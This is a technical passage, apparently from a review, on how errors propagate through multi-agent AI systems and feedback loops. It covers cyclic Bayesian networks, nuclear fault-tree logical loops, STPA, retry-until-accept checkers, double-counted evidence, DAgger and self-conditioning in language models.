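| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, outputs combined at the end | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate with one another | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Agents with a central coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus some direct exchange | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Kim, Gu and colleagues call the published factors "trace-level". They estimated these factors by analysing the tokens in records of the agents' work, and they use one constant for each architecture on all six benchmarks. They separately define a task-level factor, the ratio of failure probabilities. The two are easy to confuse because the paper's list of metrics calls this ratio "error amplification". The debating agents illustrate the difference, with a trace-level factor of 7.8 but the highest success rate of all.

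The assumptions in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* also rule out a 17.2-fold increase in failures. The paper counts a team as failing if at least one member's error survives to the final output. By the union bound, a team of *n* equally reliable agents then fails at most *n* times as often as one agent. The independent teams in the study had three agents, so under these assumptions they could fail at most three times as often.

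The trace-level factor was a weak predictor of success in the study's statistical model. Its main effect was not significant (p = 0.66), and neither was its interaction with the number of tools. Its interaction with the single agent's success rate was significant on its own (p = 0.02), but not after correction for the number of effects tested. Kim, Gu and colleagues conclude that efficiency and overhead explain the differences between architectures better than error propagation does. The independent agents also shared the token budget of a single agent, so part of their lower success rate may come from each having fewer tokens to use.

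The success rate depended much more on the task. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions, a central coordinator raised it from 34.9% to 63.1%. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each action changes what the next one can use, independent agents lowered it from 56.8% to 17.0%. Even with this drop, the largest in the study, the failure rate rose by a factor of only 1.9.

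## Why feedback loops break acyclic risk models, and three repairs

When agents revise their answers after reading each other's, they form a feedback loop, because each answer can influence a later answer by the same agent. A Bayesian network must be acyclic, so it can't represent this loop directly. PropUQ-MAS kept its graph acyclic by drawing a new node for every message.

The network's formula multiplies probabilities in causal order, and in the running example the products for all eight outcomes add up to 100%. A loop has no first variable. If A depends on B and B depends on A, an analyst can still multiply P(A | B) by P(B | A) for each of the four combinations of values, but the products need not add up to 100%. The table shows these sums for three examples from *On the Foundations of Cycles in Bayesian Networks* (Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2023).

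| Rule for A | Rule for B | Sum of the products | Joint distributions that fit both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| copies B | copies A | 200% | infinitely many |
| copies B | negates A | 0% | none |
| true 75% of the time if B is false, 50% if B is true | the same, with A and B exchanged | 106% | one |

When each variable copies the other, the two must match, but both could be true anywhere from 0 to 100% of the time. When A copies B and B negates A, no combination of values satisfies both rules. In the last example, both variables are false 10% of the time, and each of the other three combinations occurs 30% of the time.

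Adding randomness to the contradictory rules doesn't remove the contradiction. If A copies B 90% of the time and B negates A 90% of the time, A's rule implies that the two agree 90% of the time, but B's rule implies 10%. Less obvious conflicts are likely whenever people measure the two tables separately, because the tables specify four numbers and three are enough to fix the joint distribution of two yes-or-no variables. In an example from Baier and colleagues, one study records how many fever patients have Covid-19 and another records how many Covid-19 patients have a fever. Fever is a symptom of the infection and may also make infection more likely, so neither arrow is clearly wrong.

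Such cycles are common. Clarke, Leuridan and Williamson (2013), in *Modelling mechanisms with causal cycles*, found 154 pictures of causal processes in a medical textbook, of which 51 contained a cycle. The running example acquires one if the checker's rejection triggers a new search. With *R* for the retriever's success, *W* for a correct answer and *A* for acceptance, the arrows then run

*R* → *W* → *A* → *R*.

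### Logical loops in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have met the same problem in fault trees for decades. A plant's electrical equipment needs cooling water, and the pumps that supply the water need electricity. Yang, Han and Jin, in *Treatment of Logical Loops in PSA for Risk Based Decision Making*, call such mutual dependencies logical loops, and note that most fault-tree software of their time could not handle them. In a simplified plant with a backup source of cooling water for the power supply, the rules are:

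- power fails if its own hardware fails, or if the water supply and the backup both fail;
- the water supply fails if its own hardware fails, or if power fails.

Substituting the second rule into the first gives three ways to lose power: a power hardware fault, a water hardware fault combined with a failed backup, or a loss of power combined with a failed backup. The last one makes the loss of power its own cause.

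Suppose the backup has failed but all other hardware is sound. The rules then allow two states. Either both systems keep each other running, or both are down and neither can start. As with the variables that copy each other, the rules alone don't determine which state the plant is in.

Yang and colleagues' software expands the fault tree from the top and deletes any branch in which a system's failure leads back to itself. In the simplified plant, this leaves only the first two ways to lose power. If each system's hardware fails 1% of the time, the backup fails 10% of the time, and these failures are independent, power fails 1.1% of the time. Keeping the third way and assuming that the systems are down whenever the rules allow it would give 10.9%. The 1.1% figure is right for a plant that was running before anything broke, and the 10.9% figure is right for one that is trying to restart after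 a total blackout. Deleting the branches therefore amounts to assuming that the plant was running at the start, even though the fault tree has no variable for time.

### Cutting an arrow

The simplest repair is to remove one arrow from each loop. An analyst looks for the dependence that seems to matter least, deletes it, and fills in the table of the affected variable without that parent. Cutting the retry arrow in the running example gives

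*R* → *W* → *A*,

which is the original network. It needs no new data, and it still gives the right probabilities for the first attempt. But it has no place for a second search, so it can't predict how many questions eventually receive an accepted answer or how many of those answers are wrong. The insurance workflow's network made a similar cut by keeping only final accepted outputs.

Cutting an arrow is safest when the loop takes longer to close than the period the model covers. If a service adds accepted answers to its document collection overnight, an analyst could cut the arrow when forecasting today's error rate, but over a month the loop would close about thirty times.

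The analyst also has to choose data that match the cut. A retriever success rate estimated from logs that mix first and repeated searches would already include some effect of the loop, so the network would describe neither the first attempt nor the whole process.

Nuclear analysts used to cut loops by hand, and Yang and colleagues tested that practice on a plant model with five loops among its power, water and compressed-air systems. The cut model listed accidents in which the loss of backup cooling disabled normal power, even though nothing had gone wrong that would require the backup. It overstated the importance of the backup and understated that of the power hardware, so an engineer who used its importance rankings to schedule maintenance would give too much attention to the backup.

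Cutting an arrow can also hide that the original rules had no single answer. Baier and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing or reversing an arrow reduced infinitely many possible distributions to one. For example, if A and B copy each other, the loop leaves their shared probability open. An analyst who deletes the arrow into A must choose a probability for A, which then determines B's, so the result looks determinate because of the analyst's choice.

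### Unrolling the loop in time

The second repair gives every variable a separate copy for each round, and points the looping arrow at the next round:

*R*₁ → *W*₁ → *A*₁ → *R*₂ → *W*₂ → *A*₂ → …

This is a dynamic Bayesian network, which has no cycles, so the ordinary formula works again. The analyst needs a starting state, a length for each step, and tables that describe how one round affects the next. For the retry loop, the starting state is the first search and each step is one attempt. The operator also has to specify when the system stops, perhaps after the first acceptance or the third rejection.

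The drawing still lacks a direct link between the two searches. Both use the same question and document collection, so a passage the retriever missed once is probably harder than average to find. Adding an arrow from *R*₁ to *R*₂ allows for this. Without it, the first search can affect the second only through the checker's verdict, so two questions with the same verdict would have the same chance of success on the next search, however hard they were.

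Attempts provide a natural time step, but many loops don't have one. Clarke and colleagues describe how a high concentration of thyroid hormone suppresses the signals that trigger its release. Over long periods the concentration tends to return to its usual level, but over short periods parts of the system can move away from it. The same process could therefore appear to run away in a short study and correct itself in a longer one. Clarke and colleagues recommend dynamic Bayesian networks as one way to model change over time, but Baier and colleagues warn that inventing a time order can produce spurious results.

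If the tables stay the same from round to round and each round depends only on the one before, the unrolled network is a Markov chain. An analyst can then describe the system by listing its states and the probabilities of moving between them. The list needs an entry for every combination of the variables' values, so it grows quickly as variables are added. Andrews and Tolo point out in *Dynamic and Dependent Tree Theory (D2T2)* that this can make even moderately sized systems unmanageable. Markov models of equipment also usually assume constant failure and repair rates, which is a poor description of parts that wear out. Simulation can relax that assumption, but it needs many runs when failures are rare.

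Their solution is to use the computationally demanding model only for the components that depend on one another. Suppose two pumps share a load, so that when one fails, the other works harder and is more likely to fail. A small Markov or simulation model covers the pumps, and a fault tree covers the rest of the plant. An engineer could treat a retry loop the same way, unrolling only the retriever, writer and checker and entering their combined result as one node in a larger acyclic network. That node would be enough to calculate the larger system's reliability, but finding which attempt caused an error would still require the unrolled model.

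### Solving for a fixed point

The third repair keeps the loop and looks for a fixed point, which is a state, or a distribution over states, that another round would leave unchanged. This removes the need to follow every round, but a fixed point has to exist, and the answer is unambiguous only if there is exactly one.

Yang and colleagues describe a fixed-point method for coupled systems that repeats a substitution until nothing changes. In the simplified plant, the analyst starts with hardware faults alone and ignores the dependence between power and water. In the next round, the analyst adds a water fault combined with a failed backup as a cause of power failure, and a power fault as a cause of water failure. Another round adds nothing new, so the method has converged. On the larger plant, the method gave exactly the same results as deleting the circular branches, but someone had to review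 the list of failures after every round.

The starting point again determines which solution the method finds, so starting with every system down would lead to the blackout state instead. When components exchange numbers, repeated substitution settles if a small change shrinks on each pass around the loop, but may never settle if the change grows.

Later nuclear methods try to avoid the repeated review. *Method based on directed graph and binary decision diagram* (Yuan and Huifang, 2020) breaks the loops without iteration, including some in which systems depend on one another in combination. *A graphical method for breaking logical loops based on multi-tree structure* (Yang, Miao and Li, 2020) does so with simplified trees, but still describes logical loops as a longstanding challenge.

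Baier and colleagues extend the idea to probabilities. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a cutset, which is a group of variables that includes at least one from every loop. These variables carry information from one round to the next.
2. For each combination of their values, use the ordinary Bayesian network formula to calculate the probabilities of their values in the next round. Together these probabilities form a matrix **P**.
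3. Find a distribution γ over the cutset that satisfies γ = γ**P**.
4. Use γ as the starting distribution and calculate the other variables from their tables.

The third step always has a solution when there are finitely many states, even if the original tables contradict each other. The solution is unique if every entry in the tables lies strictly between 0 and 1. Baier and colleagues expect most practical networks to meet this condition, because a probability of exactly 0 or 1 often reflects a modelling mistake. This reasoning applies less well to compound systems, which contain many rules that really are certain, such as "stop after an acceptance".

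In the retry loop, for example, the process stops once the checker accepts an answer, and that answer, correct or wrong, can't change afterwards. Any mixture of correct and wrong outcomes is therefore a fixed point. The operator can't determine what share of accepted answers is correct from the fixed-point equation alone, because that share depends on how the attempts begin and proceed. Unrolling is the better repair for finding it.

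If all the rates are between 0 and 1, an analyst could make the long-run distribution unique by starting a new question after every acceptance. But this distribution describes attempts, so a question that needs five attempts counts five times as much as a question that needs one. It would be better for estimating how busy the retriever is than for estimating how many users receive wrong answers.

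The choice of cutset can also change the result. The rules in which A copies B and B negates A have no joint distribution. Baier and colleagues' definition still gives them a long-run distribution for every cutset, but these distributions differ in how often A and B have the same value.

| Variables carried to the next round | How often A and B agree |
|---|---|
| A | never |
| B | always |
| both | half the time |

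If only A carries over, the network calculates B from the current A, so the two always differ. A copies B only when the next round begins. Baier and colleagues prove that the tables of variables outside the cutset always hold exactly. For a variable in the cutset, only the overall probability has to match.

The choice of cutset affects how to read the retry loop's results. If the checker's verdict carries over, the distribution pairs each answer with the verdict on the previous attempt, so an engineer who used it to calculate the accuracy of accepted answers would be using the wrong verdicts. Carrying over the retriever's result instead pairs each answer with its own verdict. Baier and colleagues treat the choice of cutset as the step where the modeller applies knowledge of the particular system.

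Even a unique fixed point may be irrelevant to a system that runs for only a short time. Suppose A and B copy each other with a 0.1% chance of error at each copy. In the long run, A is true half the time. But if A starts out true and the loop runs for ten rounds, it still has a 98% chance of being true at the end.

### Perception errors inside a control loop

In a vehicle, the loop passes through the physical world. If a vision network misreads the vehicle's position, the controller steers wrongly, and the camera takes its next image from a different place. Deglurkar and colleagues left such closed-loop cases to future work, but other researchers analyse them with Markov chains.

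*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) sets out a general procedure that starts with a confusion matrix, which counts how often a classifier reports each class for each true class. The analyst divides each count by the total for its true class to get probabilities, then combines these with the controller's response to each report. The result is a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from each state of the vehicle to every other state. Standard software can then calculate the chance that the vehicle satisfies a requirement such as "never enter the crossing while a pedestrian is there". According to the paper, such software has handled chains with billions of states.

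The procedure builds one chain for each true state of the surroundings, and an analyst who knows how likely each state is can average the results. The procedure assumes that the state doesn't change. A pedestrian who reacts to the car would violate this assumption, because the surroundings would then be part of the loop.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies the approach to an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. Its network estimates the heading error, among other quantities, and sorts it into classes. The network correctly classified 4,748 of the 7,035 test images whose true class was 0 (67.5%) and wrongly assigned class 0 to 91 of the 2,101 whose true class was 1 (4.3%).

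A small chain with invented rules of motion shows how such rates determine the probability of a safety violation. Class 0 means on course and class 1 means off course. An aircraft on course veers off whenever the network misreads its heading, which happens 32.5% of the time. An aircraft off course recovers at the next step unless the network reports class 0, which happens 4.3% of the time and makes the aircraft leave the taxiway. Starting on course, the aircraft has a 1.4% chance of leaving the taxiway within two steps (0.325 × 0.043) and a 9.4% chance within ten.

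The calculation assumes that the network's errors depend only on the aircraft's current state, so that, given that state, a misreading at one step doesn't make another more likely at the next. This may not hold for real cameras, because glare or a worn line can affect many images in a row. If the aircraft left the taxiway only after two consecutive misreadings while off course, and errors were independent, its chance of leaving would be 0.18% each time it veered off course. If the cause of the first error always persisted into the second image, the chance would be 4.3%, or 23 times as high. A confusion matrix can't distinguish the two cases because it doesn't record the order of the images.

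*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) partly addresses this by building a separate chain, with its own error probabilities, for each environmental condition. Suppose the 4.3% were an average of 1% in daylight and 34% at dusk, with one run in ten at dusk. The chance of two consecutive misreadings would then be 1.2%, more than six times the figure from a single average rate, because the light acts as a hidden common cause that lasts for the whole run. Within each condition, however, the chain still treats errors at successive steps as independent, so it would not account for linked errors caused by a patch of glare that lasts for three images.

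### Loops missing from models of AI risk

The harm that AI systems might do to society can involve similar feedback loops, but these loops are harder to measure. If criminals use AI to write better phishing messages, defenders may install better filters, and the criminals may change their methods in response. Successful attacks may also attract more attackers. A model that stops at the first attack omits these reactions.

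*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) compares AI systems to nuclear control systems, since both have complex feedback loops and can suffer cascading failures, but adds that fault trees may not be enough for AI because AI systems can create failure paths that nobody listed. Assessors using its framework trace paths from features of an AI system to harms in society, and also backwards from the harms. Tracing in both directions helps them find missing steps, but it doesn't represent feedback. To represent feedback, they would also have to trace how a harm changes the system, its users or its defences, and continue the path from there.

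*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk from nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack. The paper models each one as an acyclic Bayesian network with four main factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Experts estimate how these factors would change with an AI model's scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time raised the estimated annual damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

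They describe their models as "static, forward-looking mappings" from AI capabilities to risks, and argue that these can adapt to a changing risk environment. The models can adapt in that an analyst can enter a higher benchmark score and get a new estimate, but that estimate doesn't include reactions to the attacks it predicts.

Suppose 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $200,000 of damage. Annual damage is then $10 million. If the 50 successes attracted 25 new attackers, damage the next year would rise to $12.5 million. If defenders also reduced the success rate to 3%, that year's damage would be $7.5 million. The static estimate of $10 million could therefore be too low or too high for the second year, depending on which reaction is stronger.

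Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, recommend Bayesian networks for deciding when cyber risk from AI has become intolerable. They reject fault trees partly because a static structure makes it hard to keep up with adaptive AI systems, whereas a Bayesian network can update its probabilities as evidence arrives. This updating is useful, but it doesn't model feedback. A report of more phishing changes the analyst's estimate of how much phishing there is, but the network can't represent how attackers or defenders respond next month unless it has separate nodes for next month. Jackson and colleagues do say that analysts must regularly review the network's structure as well as its numbers.

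A later paper with some of the same authors, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), draws on a workshop with 22 experts. It states that standard Bayesian networks can't directly represent recursive feedback loops without extensions, and it describes most current risk models as snapshots of one likely attack against one assumed defence. But attackers and defenders respond to each other within a single attack, which may last hours or weeks, and both change their practices from month to month.

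According to the workshop paper, it is technically feasible to add time-indexed nodes, rules for how defenders respond, or explicit feedback between attack and defence, but these additions need many more parameters, and the data are already poor. Even without time steps, ten parameters have 45 pairwise correlations, which most models set to zero.

How much unrolling enlarges a model depends on how the analyst assumes the system changes over time. Ten variables followed for twelve months become 120 variables, with 7,140 possible pairs. If the same rules applied every month and each month depended only on the previous one, the analyst would need to consider only 45 pairs within a month and 100 between consecutive months. This reduction holds only if attackers and defenders react in the same way all year, which is doubtful when AI capabilities change quickly.

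The workshop paper also discusses keeping the models static and replacing them often, which amounts to unrolling the loop by hand, with a new model for each period. Each new model can capture earlier reactions but still omits those that occur during its own period. Another option is agent-based modelling, which simulates attackers and defenders as separate actors who respond to one another. It would allow loops of any shape, but someone would still have to specify how each actor responds. Participants worried that the field lacks the resources to keep any of these models current.

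### STPA, which starts from the loops

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) doesn't need an acyclic graph because it doesn't calculate probabilities. Nancy Leveson, one of the two researchers behind the 1986 experiment on separately written programs, developed it with colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The workshop paper lists it among the established methods that researchers have considered adapting to AI.

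An STPA team first lists the losses it wants to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. It then draws the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller acts on a process and receives feedback about the result. The team examines every control action for four kinds of mistake, then looks for what might cause each one.

In the retry loop, the checker is the controller, a new search is its control action, and the next answer is its feedback. The table shows how each of the four kinds of mistake applies to this loop.

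| Kind of mistake | Example in the retry loop |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't act when it should | the checker accepts a wrong answer, so no new search takes place |
| It acts when it shouldn't | it rejects a correct answer, and the next search leads to a wrong one |
| It acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | it rejects the answer after the user has already seen it |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | the system gives up before finding the right passage, or keeps trying until a wrong answer gets through |

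An acyclic network of the first attempt includes accepted wrong answers, but it can't represent a later wrong answer replacing a correct one, or a wrong answer accepted on the fifth attempt. Even the unrolled network omits the late rejection, because it has no variable for when the user sees the answer. STPA can therefore show which variables and arrows a numerical model needs.

It can't show which of the mistakes is most common or whether a limit of three attempts is safer than five. To find out, the operator would have to unroll the loop and measure how the retriever, writer and checker perform on repeated attempts, which may differ from how they perform on the first.

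## How feedback changes the size of the uncertainty

Suppose an error passes from one round of a loop to the next, multiplied by a factor *a*, and each round adds a constant bias *b* and some random noise:

error next round = *a* × (error this round) + *b* + noise.

Engineers call *a* the loop gain. It is the product of the slopes of the components around the loop, so two components with slopes of 2 and 0.45 give a gain of 0.9. If *a* lies between −1 and 1 and the noise is independent from round to round with a standard deviation of 1, the error's standard deviation settles at 1/√(1 − *a*²) and its bias settles at *b*/(1 − *a*). The table uses *b* = 1.

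| Loop gain | Noise settles at | Bias settles at |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 0 (no loop) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 100 |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

At a gain of 0.9, noise and bias enter each round at the same size, but the accumulated bias ends up more than four times as large as the accumulated noise, because noise from different rounds partly cancels while a constant bias adds up in the same direction. If the operator knows only that the bias is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the bias is epistemic uncertainty. It makes up half of the variance after one round and 95% in the long run. The same effect occurred without a loop in the batch of 1,000 questions.

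With a gain of 1.1, the bias reaches 57 and the noise 14.5 after 20 rounds, and both keep growing. A corrective loop lowers the gain. If a vehicle's sideways errors simply add up, the gain is 1. A controller that removes half of the error at each step reduces the gain to 0.5, which holds the bias at 2. A controller that removes 190% of the error has a gain of −0.9, which leaves less bias than the first but twice the noise. Correction cannot remove a bias in the controller's own sensor. If the sensor has a constant error of 2 metres, the vehicle will settle 2 metres from the right line.

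### Retrying until the checker accepts

In the running example, the checker accepts 85.6% of first attempts, and 97.1% of the accepted answers are right. If the system retries until the checker accepts an answer, and the probabilities are the same on every attempt regardless of what happened before, 97.1% of final answers are right. The system then makes an average of 1.17 attempts per question.

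The result is very different if the writer gives the same answer every time it tries a question, so that it is always right on 87.5% of questions and always wrong on the rest. The checker accepts a wrong answer 20% of the time, so if it judges each attempt independently, it will eventually accept every wrong answer, after five attempts on average. Only 87.5% of final answers are then right, the same as with no checker.

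| Attempts allowed | Fresh draws: answered | Fresh draws: right, of those answered | Same answer each time: answered | Same answer each time: right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 97.1% | 85.6% | 97.1% |
| 2 | 97.9% | 97.1% | 91.8% | 95.1% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 97.1% | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 97.1% | 95.9% | 91.2% |
| no limit | 100% | 97.1% | 100% | 87.5% |

An operator can tell whether retries give fresh draws or repeated answers by grading some of the answers the checker accepted and sorting them by the attempt on which they were accepted. The share that is right is 97.1% at every attempt with fresh draws, but with repeated answers it falls to 68% on the second attempt and 12% on the third.

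Real systems probably lie between these extremes. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 samples per problem on a set of mathematics problems and found that correct solutions to many of them exist but are rare. If the writer gets a question right with probability *p* on each attempt, retrying until acceptance multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. If *p* were 5% on one question in ten and 96.7% on the others, the average would still be 87.5% per attempt, but unlimited retries would raise it to 91.4%.

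Measured checkers are often worse than the invented one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) used a randomly chosen language-model judge on answers to mathematics problems. The judge accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, so acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only 1.8. With that judge, even fresh draws would raise the running example from 87.5% to only 92.8%. A majority vote over nine judge calls raised the acceptance of right answers slightly, to 95.5%, but raised the acceptance of wrong ones by a larger proportion, to 53.4%. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites another language-model checker with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on the same set of problems, but also a stricter one with 2.0% and 39.2%. A strict checker suits a retry loop better, because a wrongly rejected answer leads to another attempt while a wrongly accepted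 one ends the loop.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A loop can also make a system overconfident by returning old evidence as if it were new. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and one document doubles them, which justifies 67% confidence. The system then writes four summaries of that document and stores them in the collection it searches. A component that later finds all five texts and treats them as independent will double the odds five times, to 32 to 1, or 97% confidence.

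*State Estimation* (2026), on methods for robots and vehicles, describes this kind of circular reasoning in two connected robots. They take turns sending each other their position estimates, and each combines what it receives with its own estimate as if the two were independent. For independent estimates, the precisions (one divided by the variance) add. If each robot starts with a variance of 1, the receiving robot's precision after successive messages is 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13. After the fifth message, the receiving robot calculates a variance of 0.08, but the true variance is 0.53 because the two robots still have only two measurements between them.

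The first message added new information because the original measurements were independent. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) therefore recommends exchanging only new information where possible. Similarly, a question-answering service can record where each text came from, so that five texts with the same origin count only once.

When nobody knows how far two estimates overlap, engineers can use covariance intersection. This method averages the precisions instead of adding them. For estimates of a single number with variances *P*₁ and *P*₂, the combined variance *P* is given by

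1/*P* = ω/*P*₁ + (1 − ω)/*P*₂,

where the engineer chooses ω between 0 and 1. The combined estimate weights the two inputs in the same proportions as the terms on the right. In an example from *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026), two estimates with a variance of 1 give a combined variance of 1, whereas the independence formula would give 0.5. The robots could exchange messages forever without claiming any more precision than they started with. Averaging log odds in the same way would leave the claim supported by five copies at 67%.

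The method can still reduce overall uncertainty when the two estimates are precise in different directions. Suppose one robot's position has a variance of 1 from north to south and 9 from east to west, and the other robot's variances are the reverse. With ω at one half, the combined variance is 1.8 in both directions. If the two robots' errors were independent, it would be 0.9. The guarantee holds for any correlation, provided that neither robot understates its own variance. However, *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) shows that the resulting bound can be very conservative.

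Counting the same evidence twice is sometimes tolerable. Belief propagation calculates the probabilities in a Bayesian network by passing messages between neighbouring variables, and it is exact when at most one path connects any two of them. When there are several paths, evidence can travel in a loop and be counted again as if it were new. The method, then called loopy belief propagation, still decodes turbo codes, a type of error-correcting code, almost as well as theory allows. Decoding only requires finding the more likely value of each bit, and overconfidence alone doesn't change which value that is. If a value's probability is overstated as 97% instead of 67%, for example, the decoder still chooses the same value.

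Murphy, Weiss and Jordan (2013), in *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference*, compared the method's results with exact ones on four kinds of network. The messages often settled, and the probabilities were then good approximations. But on one real network, QMR, the probabilities oscillated and bore no obvious relation to the right answers. Simple ways of stopping the oscillation led to wrong results, so settling is useful evidence of accuracy only when it happens without such intervention.

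### Actions that change later inputs

When a component acts on the world, its mistakes can put it in situations that its training never covered. Imitation learning is the standard example. A learner copies an expert's recorded actions and errs with some small probability ε per step in the situations the expert encountered. Once it makes a mistake, it may enter a situation the expert never met, where its error rate can be much higher. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. If *J* is the expected total cost over *T* steps, and no step costs more than 1, then

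*J*(learner) ≤ *J*(expert) + *T*²ε.

The bound grows with the square of *T* because the first mistake can happen on any of *T* steps and can lead to mistakes on every step after it. Suppose the learner has a 0.1% chance of a mistake on each step while it is on the expert's path, but leaves the path at its first mistake and errs on every step from then on. Over 100 steps it makes 4.9 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 if its error rate stayed at 0.1%. Over 200 steps it makes 18.8, nearly four times as many. The bound is 10 mistakes for 100 steps and 40 for 200.

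Recovery prevents this growth. Ross and colleagues show that if one mistake never adds more than *u* to the cost of the rest of the run, the total extra cost is at most *uT*ε, which grows only in proportion to *T*. But ε must then be the error rate in the situations that the learner itself gets into. Their method, DAgger, trains for those situations:

1. Train the learner on the expert's recorded actions.
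2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it encounters.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations, and add the answers to the training data.
4. Retrain on all the data, and repeat from step two.

In a kart-racing game, a learner trained only on an expert's laps kept falling off the track however many laps it saw, because the laps were all similar and never showed how to recover. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, it never fell off. In a handwriting task, where the only prediction fed back as input was the previous letter, DAgger raised accuracy only from 83.6% to 85.5%. The method requires the expert's time, since someone has to label situations that the learner has often caused by its own mistakes.

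Planting artificial mistakes in the training data would take fewer resources. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried this on simple tasks in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. The models did not improve significantly, and even when they detected an error of their own, they often repeated it. The researchers attribute much of the failure to differences between the planted errors and the models' own, a mismatch that DAgger avoids.

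Language-model agents also complete more tasks when they recover from every error. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 20.6% when they recovered from none and 18.0% when they recovered from only some. Recovery and completion may both be more likely on easier tasks, so the gap doesn't measure how much improving recovery would help. But agents that recovered from only some errors did no better than those that recovered from none, which suggests that one lasting error can cancel the benefit of fixing the others.

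### Models that read their own mistakes

A language model's earlier outputs usually remain in its context, the text it reads before writing the next one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether mistakes in these earlier outputs cause more mistakes. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word in a list. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so the task needed no planning or outside knowledge.

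They then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount, even if the total was already wrong. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models were more accurate after long histories without errors, but errors in their earlier answers still lowered their accuracy, even in models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2.

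Self-conditioning changes how errors cluster. Suppose a model errs on 1% of turns until its first mistake and on 5% afterwards. Over 100 turns it makes 2.5 errors on average, compared with 1.0 at a constant 1%. But its chance of a perfect run is 37% in both cases, because the model has no mistakes to read until it makes one. Self-conditioning therefore can't explain why models fail to complete long runs without any error. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B's chance of an unbroken run fell below half within 15 turns, and that decline must have other causes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that the chance of a first error of each kind rose with length for recognising duplicates but not for other operations.

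Qwen3 models that reason in writing before each answer were unaffected by earlier errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be partly because their earlier reasoning was not kept in the context. Other models improved when they could see only the most recent turns. Asking models to recheck their totals gave mixed results. The task is artificial, but Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20 to 48% resembled self-conditioning.

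Later tests give less reason for optimism about reasoning models. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked models the same question after showing them wrong answers presented as their own. Accuracy on spatial problems fell for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by an average of 37%. Gemini's accuracy fell even though it was allowed to reason first. On programming problems the average drop was 36%, but each model was tested only on problems it had already failed once. These results don't contradict the earlier experiment with sums, because repeating an earlier answer to the same question is more natural than copying an old error into a new sum.

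Nam and colleagues also asked seven smaller models each question 50 times and measured how much each model's answers varied. The table gives the entropy of the answers from three of these models on four-option science questions, where the maximum is 2 bits.

| Earlier wrong answers shown | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.86 | 1.16 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
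| 5 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

After ten wrong answers, at least three quarters of each model's errors repeated the wrong answer it had been shown. If an engineer measured uncertainty by how much repeated samples disagreed, the measured uncertainty would therefore fall as the model repeated the mistake more often. Sampling from a fresh context would avoid this but would require another call.

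For a retry loop, this suggests removing the rejected answer before the next attempt. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) cites evidence that agents err more often when a failed attempt stays in the context, but objects that clearing it also discards the diagnosis. The objection is stronger when the mistake has changed something outside the context. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents after they saved a wrong value, edited the record of their work, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from 319 such points. They measured the share of the next few values that the model got right.

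| Change to the record | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| truthful note giving the error and the right value | 51% (with an empty note) | 66% |
| record altered as if the agent had saved the right value | 50% (unaltered) | 44% |

Both edits gave the model the right value, but the altered record also implied that nothing remained to be fixed. Some of the gap may come from the 24-step limit, which the models reached more often with the altered record. The gap still suggests that hiding a mistake works poorly unless someone also reverses its effects.

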